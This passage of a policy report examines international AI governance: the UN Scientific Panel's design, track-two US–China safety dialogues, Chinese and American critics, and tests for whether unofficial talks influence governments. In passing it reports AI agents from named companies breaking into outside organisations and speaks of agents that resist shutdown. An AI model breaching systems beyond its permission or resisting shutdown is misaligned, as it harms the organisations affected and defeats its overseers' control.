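The institute's role in the Global Digital Compact is also uncertain. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an invitation to a 2025 event in San Francisco, credits it with "neutral facilitation" of the process. The profile says only that the institute followed the negotiations closely and responded to successive drafts, which does not show that negotiators relied on its input.

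The institute goes furthest in the memo, where it claims that it "counterfactually" brought key people to agree on the need for both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, meaning that they wouldn't have agreed without it. But others were working towards the same result. The UN had proposed an expert advisory body on AI in 2020, before the institute existed, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). In October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for an international panel on AI safety, inspired by the IPCC. After the advisory body recommended the Panel and the Dialogue, Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on the terms of both, a process that Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. The institute may have helped delegations understand one another, but no confirmation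 from a government or the UN has come to light.

The institute hoped that both Washington and Beijing would support the UN Panel, and expected the work to cost about $20 million a year. But the United States voted against appointing the members, and the General Assembly provided no new money. The institute also wanted the UN Panel to give political legitimacy to Bengio's separate report on AI safety. That came closer to happening, because Bengio now leads both groups and the UN Panel cites the safety report.

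The documents contain plans for channels between the great powers, but no results. The institute doubts that talks among technical people are enough to produce lasting policy, because whole governments have to adopt the ideas. It was therefore exploring track 1.5 talks between American, Chinese and "proxy" governments. It expected much of the benefit to come from finding the rare civil servants who understand frontier AI and can persuade their colleagues. No record of such talks has come to light.

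These plans also make the institute look less neutral than it says it is. The invitation promotes the institute's independence but also discusses how the West can "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". The memo supports export controls and suggests that poorer countries, whose views people regard as independent of Washington, could help advance American interests cheaply. The team asked for criticism of these ideas and may have chosen its arguments to suit an American audience. But the public invitation linked to the memo, even though the team had marked it as sensitive, and a Chinese diplomat who read it would have good reason to ask whose interests a briefing served.

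### The Carnegie–Oxford Martin proposals

Seifert and Stauffer also contributed to the most detailed early plan for how the UN should assess AI. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop under the Chatham House Rule. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) presented proposals based on the discussion. It was published on 27 August, a few weeks before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. Its 24 authors did not necessarily agree with every point.

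They argued that one institution could not do everything the world needed. A report that covered only advanced AI would frustrate governments more worried about missing AI's economic benefits, while a broader one would take longer to write and give governments more to fight over. A report that relied on peer-reviewed research would miss the newest results, many of which companies keep secret. If governments helped write the report, they would be more likely to accept its findings, but they might weaken them.

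Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would work with governments on a broad report, produced over a cycle of several years like the IPCC's. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, continuing the work that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. They suggested that the second report could be hosted by the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, or the International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations. Pouget and colleagues thought Britain might have to keep its report going until a successor was ready.

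The General Assembly adopted a different arrangement a year later, as the table shows. The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that the UN Panel's findings do not need UN review or approval.

| | Pouget and colleagues, August 2024 | General Assembly, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UN report | Every few years | Every year, with optional briefs |
| Role of governments | Help write the report | Appoint the members and may comment, but do not approve the text |
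| Scope of the UN report | Broad, covering risks and benefits | Broad, excluding military uses |
| Assessment of advanced AI | A separate annual report by independent scientists | No new body; Bengio's separate report continues |
| Working groups | Open to different models, fixed or formed on demand | Formed as needed |

The General Assembly kept the broad scope but left governments out of the writing. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely technical UN process led by scientists, because it might dilute the discussion of AI risks and lose the political legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN Panel's members include a journalist and specialists in ethics, so it is not purely technical, but the warning still applies.

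The concern about dilution proved partly right, since the preliminary report gives extreme risks little space. But governments might not have given them more. As the paper notes, critics have accused the IPCC of making its climate predictions too optimistic in order to reach political compromises. The concern about legitimacy has less support so far, since only two states voted against the Panel's members, though one was the United States.

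The General Assembly's choice has the advantage of speed. An IPCC cycle normally takes five to seven years, so a UN panel that began work in 2025 on that schedule would have reported in 2030 at the earliest. Even the several-year cycle proposed in the paper would be slow for AI agents, which developers were barely selling when it came out. The separate annual report was expected to deal with new dangers, and that report did continue.

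Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to share some advisers, experts or staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, which can save both groups from repeating work but brings the reports closer than Pouget and colleagues may have wanted.

None of this proves that the paper influenced the resolution. The paper responded to drafts of the Compact that already contained a scientific panel. It does show that experts from the unofficial dialogues took part in the design debate, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Oliver Guest, whose manual describes how to run a track-two meeting.

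### Other routes into the UN Panel

Experts continued to make proposals after negotiations on the resolution had begun. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. They revised the white paper to take account of the first draft that negotiators had circulated on 19 March.

Other organisations sent comments on the draft. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, went through it clause by clause. In the text reproduced by ICC (2025), the UN Panel would assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. "Capabilities" was no longer on that list by August. The documents do not show who wanted it removed, and the change made little difference, because the UN Panel assessed capabilities anyway. A university group also advised on the terms of reference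 in *Submission to the United Nations* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025).

Nominations offered a more direct route to the Panel. The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew candidates from more than 140 countries. Governments could also nominate candidates. According to Digital Watch's account of the New Delhi discussion, France's special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, identified Joëlle Barral as her country's nominee, and Barral is now a member. No track-two institute is known to have put forward a successful candidate.

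Submitting evidence has been harder since the appointments. The FAQ mentions informal consultation but describes no way to send the UN Panel written evidence. The written submissions before July went to the Global Dialogue. An institute with new evidence about AI agents that resist shutdown would probably need to know a Panel member or someone in the secretariat to get it to the Panel. There is no known record of the UN Panel consulting a track-two group in this way.

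Several outside experts from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that co-chair Bengio founded, helped produce the report. Mila did not say in its announcement what they did. They already had a connection to Bengio, so their case does not show that a researcher without one could contribute.

As a founder of IDAIS, Bengio is also the clearest link between the UN Panel and the unofficial dialogues. He co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues) with Stauffer of the Simon Institute, Lu Chuanying of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Xue Lan, who has signed IDAIS statements. An idea could pass from any of these groups to the UN Panel in a conversation between co-authors. Outsiders would probably never know, because Panel members' contacts with colleagues need not appear in any public record.

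### What diplomats heard at three kinds of briefing

In 2026 R. David Edelman and his Chinese counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue appeared on stage together in Geneva, at the conference of UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. In the Brookings podcast recorded there, Edelman stressed mutual interest rather than trust. Diplomats from other countries normally learn about such a dialogue from one side's report, but at the conference they could question an American and a Chinese participant together. Both participants, however, had an interest in presenting their work as useful.

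UNIDIR can take up military AI, which lies outside the UN Panel's mandate. It planned to hold a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan at the Palais des Nations on 17 June 2026, before opening a centre on AI, peace and security, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*. The centre is meant to keep knowledge in one place as diplomats and negotiations change.

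On 5 February 2026, the UN Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN, co-hosted a two-hour breakfast meeting in New York with diplomats from Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Ambassadors, senior diplomats, UN officials, company representatives and civil society groups attended. The agenda covered the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which were both about to begin work.

The participants wanted the UN Panel to have a small core team of writers with real authority, and to review evidence openly. They thought it could mislead governments either by being so cautious about uncertainty that nobody acted, or by presenting one group's view as settled. To avoid both, they wanted the Panel to state each disagreement and the assumptions behind it, as Bengio's safety report already does.

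They also complained that countries had no common definition of "harm" and no agreed safety thresholds or tests. The UN Foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy (2026)*, does not mention loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons. Much of it deals with skills, computing power and the gap between rich and poor countries. It does not name speakers, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone raised extreme risks and found little interest.

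The Security Council is a smaller and more powerful audience, with 15 member states including the United States and China. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023. He warned that AI carried a risk of human extinction and wanted the UN to play a central role. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the speakers on 23 September 2026, and the Associated Press covered their warnings in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026).

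Altman and Amodei knew about systems that nobody outside their companies had seen, but had commercial reasons to be selective about what they disclosed. Zeng had less access to such systems but could speak as a scientist from a country that many Western officials assumed cared little about AI safety. Neither kind of speaker can replace the other. In the survey by Ebner and colleagues, experts rated companies lowest among the groups involved in AI governance because of their profit motive and lack of transparency, even though they have much of the essential knowledge.

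### AI Safety Connect

AI Safety Connect brings officials and AI specialists together twice a year, at the AI summit and during the UN General Assembly in New York. Nicolas Miailhe founded it because he thought safety discussions needed to move faster. He also co-wrote the paper on the summits with Bengio and Stauffer.

Speakers at a public session in New Delhi in February 2026 gave ministers differing advice. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, wanted countries to coordinate their reporting of AI incidents. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, wanted the leading laboratories to slow down. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared safety rules to the minimum distance between aircraft on a runway, which authorities set only after testing and simulation. Malaysia's digital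 minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules would have no practical effect unless an agency could enforce them.

The organisers also held closed meetings with scientists and senior industry figures. Miailhe promised to publish findings soon, which could inform diplomats who weren't invited. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and the Minderoo Foundation, which had paid for early rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

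### Do a few Western institutes shape what diplomats hear?

These connections give critics a reason to worry. A diplomat from a small mission without its own AI specialist may take a first course from the Simon Institute, read a paper that the institute's founders helped write, then hear a similar argument from Bengio. These may look to the diplomat like three independent opinions. Robert Trager of Oxford contributed to the 2024 assessment proposals, the 2025 plan for the UN Panel and the paper on the summits. The initiative where he works also helped organise the IDAIS meeting in London and now runs the diplomacy lab.

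Funding can influence which subjects get attention, even if funders never review the course material. An institute that depends on grants for reducing catastrophic AI risk will probably teach more about loss of control than about unemployment or translation. The Simon Institute's early aim of promoting longtermism inside the UN adds to this concern, because a diplomat attending a technical course might not know about that aim. Most funders of the institutes described here are American or European.

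But the institutes have not got everything they wanted. The General Assembly rejected the approach that Pouget and colleagues recommended for the UN report, and the Simon Institute did not get the American support it had hoped for. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026), written at New York University with Norwegian funding, Camelli and de Mooij asked governments to work towards a roadmap that would include common tests for frontier models. The first Global Dialogue produced only a summary by its co-chairs, although they had allowed until 2027 for the roadmap.

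Diplomats also hear from many others. CADE reports that more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part in the Global Dialogue. Just after it ended, an Indian law university's Centre for Communication Governance co-hosted a meeting in Geneva with strong participation from outside the West, as Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes. That group had made its own submissions to the Dialogue. The UN's attention to skills and computing power suggests that governments without large AI industries can put their own interests on the agenda.

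These numbers are less reassuring for a diplomat who has time for only one briefing. A conference of a thousand organisations does not help if only one institute offers the mission a three-part course. Independence on the UN Panel does not automatically solve the problem either. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the Panel still has to explain how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

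The evidence therefore supports the worry more strongly for the training of small missions than for decisions by the UN as a whole. The worry would be easier to assess if institutes published their teaching materials, their funders and the number of missions they had taught, without naming individual diplomats. They could also invite a Chinese or African expert to teach alongside a Western one, as UNIDIR did when it put Edelman and his Chinese counterpart on the same stage. Diplomats would then hear where the experts disagreed before having to vote or negotiate.

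## Critics who doubt that the talks help

Some critics object to the talks themselves. American hawks believe that Beijing gains more from them than Washington does. Chinese commentators suspect that Americans raise safety to hold China back. Others doubt that the participants have much influence at home, or that Chinese companies act on the dangers that Chinese scientists describe.

### What American hawks object to

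Kimmel thinks the talks are worthwhile, but he also sets out the hawks' case against them, without naming anyone who holds it. The hawks' first objection is that a long negotiation leaves things as they are, which in some fields is what Beijing wants. Meanwhile, they argue, the talks let China look like a responsible power and may delay binding rules. Kimmel adds that American officials can have the same reasons to talk and do nothing.

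Hawks also distrust the vocabulary. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer would probably call a system controllable if people can stop it, but in Chinese policy such words may refer to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. If the two governments promised that their most advanced models would be "controllable", the Americans might expect tests of whether a model resists shutdown. A Chinese regulator might instead approve a model because it runs on Chinese chips, and both governments could claim to have kept the promise.

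The hawks' most concrete example is a pledge from 2015. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. A theft violated it only if the thief meant to help a company, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise not to use frontier AI "maliciously" would have the same flaw, because it would also depend on intent.

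The named hawks mostly make a different argument, which is about who is ahead in AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If he is right, any safety agreement that slows American companies would increase that risk. His essay also opposed safety regulation within the United States. Transformer describes how technology companies have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an adversarial strategy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which Ivanka Trump shared online. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute replied in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that cooperation would serve American interests much better.

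Anthropic takes a milder position. In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, the company supports engaging China on safety "to the extent this is possible", but it expects engagement to work best if the United States has first tightened export controls and kept its advantage in computing power.

Scepticism about the talks extends beyond people who want to win an AI race. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people active in unofficial AI talks, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials thought productive official talks were more likely than not on only two topics. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly all 12. Kimmel found most of his respondents through his own professional contacts, so their ratings are weak evidence of what either group as a whole thinks. But the gap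 is what one would expect if unofficial participants underestimate how hard it is to get a government to agree to anything.

### The reply to the hawks

Talks give Beijing extra time only if Washington waits for them to finish, and it has not. In September 2026, while think tanks and companies from both countries were meeting informally before a summit between Trump and Xi, American security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese organisations of copying American models. The accusation made the talks harder, but it shows that officials did not hold back to protect them.

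Differences in vocabulary are a reason to hold track-two meetings, since scholars can compare definitions before governments sign anything. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries showed that the two sides define "loss of control" differently, which could have ruined an official agreement. The glossaries did not resolve this difference, and a diplomat who has not read them could still overlook it.

The 2015 pledge is a good argument against promises that depend on intent, but a weaker one against a promise to report an AI accident within a day, because the other government will know whether the message arrived. A government could still keep quiet about an accident that nobody abroad had noticed.

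Kimmel's own answer is to limit the safety talks to dangers that threaten both countries and leave out their worst disputes. Export controls already have their own economic channels, he argues, and the two countries will never agree about censorship. Catherine Thorbecke, in a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Korea Times as *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, wants the talks only to show each side the other's fears and precautions, not to produce a package deal. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects leaders without that knowledge to assume the worst.

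The hawks have a stronger case when they say that Beijing gains standing. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the danger of superhuman AI, has collected statements by Chinese leaders to show that they are willing to cooperate. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for example, warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Such speeches are easy to make and improve China's image, especially in countries that resent American dominance. They are useful evidence of what Beijing will discuss, but not of the concessions it would make, which are what hawks want to know about.

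Some senior American officials are hawkish about the AI race but still support narrow talks with China. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists. By September he was warning that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead. On 14 September Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Later that month he and Xi agreed on the incident channel.

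### Chinese critics and the fear of containment

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking leading companies to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. He also proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which he hoped would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

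Global Times, a newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) gives the argument in more detail. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, when the gap would be wider. It listed three measures:

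- a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them;
- action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one;
- tighter security at AI companies, to stop anyone stealing the "weights", the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The third measure would also keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, so it is hard to call it mere containment. But Anthropic's post on 2028 does follow the order of events that the newspaper described. A Chinese official who read both texts could reasonably conclude that the company was inviting China to negotiate from a weaker position.

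Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said in Global Times that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)). China Daily compared the proposed slowdown to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a framework without China "is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

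Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Washington had already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and could use AI safety in the same way.

Xiao Qian's reaction is more telling because she has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue from the start and has a professional interest in its success. On 3 September, she still argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. After Amodei's essay, she told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed. She said they wanted to work with the Americans on frontier risks, but the essay suggested there was less room to do so than they had expected.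 She also told her interviewers, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, that linking safety to national security makes any cooperation harder.

Xiao was blunter, telling Global Times that she thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies partly to protect his own, because their cheap open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. An analysis from Fudan University had also covered possible commercial motives behind an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause. Amodei does have a commercial interest, but that doesn't make his warning false.

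The distrust extends beyond official media. In a widely shared personal blog post, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the developer DeepSeek, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone (Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also described himself as trapped in an arms race because other companies would carry on if he stopped, which is close to what American researchers say about China.

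Chinese readers do not reject every Western warning. When Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, the influential WeChat account AI Era summarised it faithfully and called him "gentle", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The contrast with September is imperfect evidence, because a technology account and a party newspaper serve different purposes, but it suggests that the warnings themselves cause less offence than the plans to hold China back.

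### How far the containment argument reaches

The Chinese critics' argument is strong against some proposals and weak against others. If both countries stopped training larger models, the one that was ahead would stay ahead. The country with the best models would also find a shared cap on computing power easier to accept. Chinese participants have good reason to ask what they would get in return.

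But a promise to warn each other about runaway agents does not preserve anyone's lead, and neither does an agreement that chatbots should refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, if it applies equally to both countries. Most of the security specialists' proposals are of this kind. American export controls would also continue whether or not scholars met, so a Chinese boycott of the talks would not restore China's access to the chips.

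The critics themselves leave room for this reply. China Daily ended by asking the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which implies that the risk is more than an excuse. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concluded that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set standards. On that reading, China cares as much about who writes the rules as about their content.

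### What the Chinese institutions are

Many in the West suspect that Chinese participants only repeat what their government tells them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* accepts that this happens, but finds that experts have considerable leeway while the leadership has not settled on a view. Chinese experts may also speak about safety partly to join an international group of prominent scientists. A visiting American therefore has to consider each speaker's institution and connections.

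| Institution | Relation to the Chinese state | Senior figures and their access |
|---|---|---|
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua | Part of a state university; Chinese university presidents are generally party officials | Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Part of the same university | Xue Lan, outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
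| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua | Part of the same university | Andrew Yao, who received a public letter of praise from Xi |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security | Route to the security ministry |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise outside government | Brian Tse, founder; influence through reports and meetings |
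| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Claims government support, but no ministry is its known sponsor | Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi; Fu Ying promotes it |

Tsinghua has the widest range of connections. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* that academics are among the main people who spread policy ideas in China and often advise party leaders. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's advisory body, which published ethical norms in 2021 requiring AI to stay under human control. Xiao Qian works at both CISS and Xue's institute, and so can talk to American generals for one and AI companies for the other.

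In return for this access, Tsinghua's research priorities have to fit national objectives, and its experts sometimes defend Chinese industry in public. When Fu Ying announced CnAISDA in February 2025, she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warning about open-source models. She argued that openness helps people find faults, though she conceded that it may make misuse easier. Her argument has supporters in the West, but it also suits China, whose leading developers release their models for free.

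CICIR is a large foreign-policy institute that Western researchers generally associate with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 the ministry issued one of the broadest warnings about AI from any senior Chinese authority, covering cyberattacks, data theft, political instability and military conflict. Someone close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the warning was also a signal to Washington that there was room to talk. A CICIR scholar may therefore be well placed to carry a message to or from the ministry. American participants should assume that the scholar will also report on them.

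Concordia AI, by contrast, can publish unflattering figures about Chinese companies but has no official position from which to change them. Tse founded and runs the organisation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write Bengio's International AI Safety Report, so Concordia may be better known among foreign specialists than its formal standing in Beijing would suggest.

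### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA is the hardest of these bodies to classify. It began at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, after months in which several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national safety institute. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues suggest that forming a network let the government avoid choosing among the competing groups.

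When researchers studied CnAISDA in 2025, it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while Britain's AI safety institute had more than 100 people and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA gave a Tsinghua address and phone number, and its website appeared to exist only in English. The word order in its name also seems to depend on the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

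These details support the hawks' suspicion that the association is mainly meant for a foreign audience. Singer and colleagues largely agree that its main function is to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it to gain a place in international discussions. The association does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do.

Singer and colleagues nevertheless see CnAISDA as a victory for Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. At the launch, CnAISDA circulated a text calling for agreed red lines and early-warning thresholds for systems that might endanger humanity. If China's foreign ministry had only wanted to take part in summits, it could have left those out, just as France and India announced institutes without mentioning loss of control. Two months later the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official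 account included calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts may be gaining influence, but note that they remain a minority in Chinese AI policy.

### Western participants and their governments

Chinese participants could ask the same questions about their Western counterparts. Many of the American security specialists served presidents whose party is now out of power. The Western founders of IDAIS, Bengio and Stuart Russell, are university scientists who are free to criticise any government but cannot commit one to an agreement.

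Olcott and colleagues report that participants in the informal talks of September 2026 discussed shared evaluations of model safety, ways to disclose malicious use, and official early-warning channels. One participant took a proposal to the Trump administration, but people familiar with the matter saw no sign that it had gained support there. The American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel soon afterwards, but that does not show that the proposal had been revived.

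Official American partners can also change quickly. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after Trump took office in 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute that June. A Chinese scholar who spent 2024 getting to know its leaders would have had to build new relationships.

Some company employees, who can change a product themselves, have joined the informal talks, but the two countries' leading companies have held no formal talks with each other about frontier AI risks.

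Researchers who assess Chinese participants often take part in the talks themselves. Scott Singer's programme at Carnegie took part in the September talks, and Oliver Guest wrote a manual for organisers. These researchers know the Chinese experts better than most critics do, but they also have a reason to believe talking to them is worthwhile.

### Harms that dialogues might cause

Some supporters of the talks admit that a badly run dialogue could make AI more dangerous. Guest and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

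Warning people that AI could cause a catastrophe also tells them that it could be extremely powerful, which may make them want their own country to build it first. Guest and colleagues say they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners react this way, though they do not say that it happened at a dialogue. They recommend spending little time on military uses, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue spent much of its time on military uses for its first five years. It is unknown whether this made any participant more eager for an arms race.

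Participants may also lose influence at home if colleagues see them as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to some members of the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. There is no well-documented case of an AI scientist losing a position for attending a dialogue, but it could happen. The US government has restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted an IDAIS meeting, and American legislators have proposed limits on AI research with China. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people known to distrust the other country, which would make the group harder to dismiss as naive.

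The third danger is that participants give away useful technical knowledge. Explaining how a safeguard works may reveal how to build a stronger model. This could speed up the leading developers, leaving less time for safety work, and help more groups build dangerous systems. Employers who fear leaks may also decide not to send their best people to the talks.

No leak of this kind from an AI dialogue is publicly known. The closest evidence is the remark by the former American official at the Thailand talks, who assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence. Since the meetings are private, a leak could easily go unnoticed. But Guest and colleagues think the added risk is small, because researchers who want to share an idea can publish it, and those who think sharing is harmful will probably keep quiet at a dialogue too. The main American complaint in 2026 concerned distillation,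 which requires access to a rival's model rather than attendance at a dialogue.

Clear limits on what is shared can reduce the danger further. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. It says the countries should not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or share specialist biological knowledge. It also recommends that the American government consult developers beforehand, since an official may not recognise a trade secret.

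### Whether Chinese developers act on safety

Chinese scientists' signatures would be more persuasive if Chinese companies acted as if they agreed with what the scientists signed. According to Thorbecke's summary, Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China found that only five of the country's ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

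That is a low bar, because a company that released six models and published one test result would count among the five, whatever the test covered. But some of the other five may have tested their models privately. The figure measures what outsiders can check, and an American official would need that kind of evidence before believing that Chinese companies take precautions.

Concordia AI also found that Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers a month on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The field is growing, but universities can publish papers without any company changing a product. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had earlier signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. Some of the big signatories have probably not published results, because Concordia's count would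 otherwise be higher than five.

Interviews provide similar evidence. Executives and investors at leading Chinese AI groups told Olcott and colleagues that their companies held no serious discussions of catastrophic risk. One executive said that developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot generally expect an American company to reach human-level AI first and to have to deal with the ethical questions. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI, but investors do not seem to be discussing that danger in their meetings.

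Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down for a distant danger when they are trying to catch up. A person familiar with the regulators' thinking similarly told Olcott and colleagues that strict controls now would not serve China's interests because the country is still behind.

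China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Companies must register most new public-facing models and test them before release. The Carnegie Endowment calls China's rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. But the tests began as a way to control political content, so a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square can pass even if it would help someone attack a power station.

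Concordia AI believes AI agents are making Chinese officials worry about what systems do as well as the content they produce. If so, Beijing could act on extreme risks without a new agency, by adding tests for hacking and biological weapons to a process that companies already have to complete.

American companies are an imperfect comparison. They publish more about the dangers of their models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached three other organisations. Chinese participants can fairly ask what the published evaluations prevented, though they would be in a better position to ask if the other five Chinese developers published some too.

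## Whether unofficial talks change what governments do

People who organise unofficial talks have an incentive to claim influence over governments, and some do. Zhang Ya-Qin says many governments have used the IDAIS statements, and the Simon Institute claims to have brought key people to agree on the UN Panel. CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is more modest, calling track two a supplementary channel that builds expert consensus, which can "eventually support official talks". The US and Chinese governments have issued several official statements on AI since 2024, so outsiders can now check these for signs of such influence.

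### What would count as transfer

A convincing case of transfer would have four parts:

- A dated document shows that people in an unofficial meeting had the idea before either government adopted it.
- The idea had a known route to officials, such as a participant who briefed a ministry or an official who sat in on the meeting.
- An official text matches the idea in some distinctive detail.
- No simpler explanation fits the facts equally well. An existing policy might explain the text, or an event that alarmed both governments.

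The last part is the hardest to satisfy because scholars and officials read the same news. If an AI system shuts down a port, a think tank may recommend a hotline, and two presidents may announce one three days later without having heard of the think tank. Distinctive details are stronger evidence of influence than a general idea, such as that two governments should talk in an emergency. If scholars proposed a warning within 24 hours through a civilian office, and the official text contained exactly that, coincidence would be much less likely.

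The test will miss some real cases, partly because a ministry may keep its files closed for decades. A claim that fails it is unproven but may still be true.

### Two cases from the Cold War

Historians know more about Pugwash, because some archives have opened and many participants have told their stories. In September 1962, official talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck on inspection. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow suspected that they would spy. At a Pugwash conference in London that month, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", which could record tremors on Soviet soil with few foreign visits. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President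 Kennedy offering to accept three of them.

This case largely meets the test. The proposal came first, Soviet scientists could report it at home, and three months later the letter proposed the same unusual device. The one doubt is where the idea originated. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, so Moscow may have used the conference to try out an offer it was already considering.

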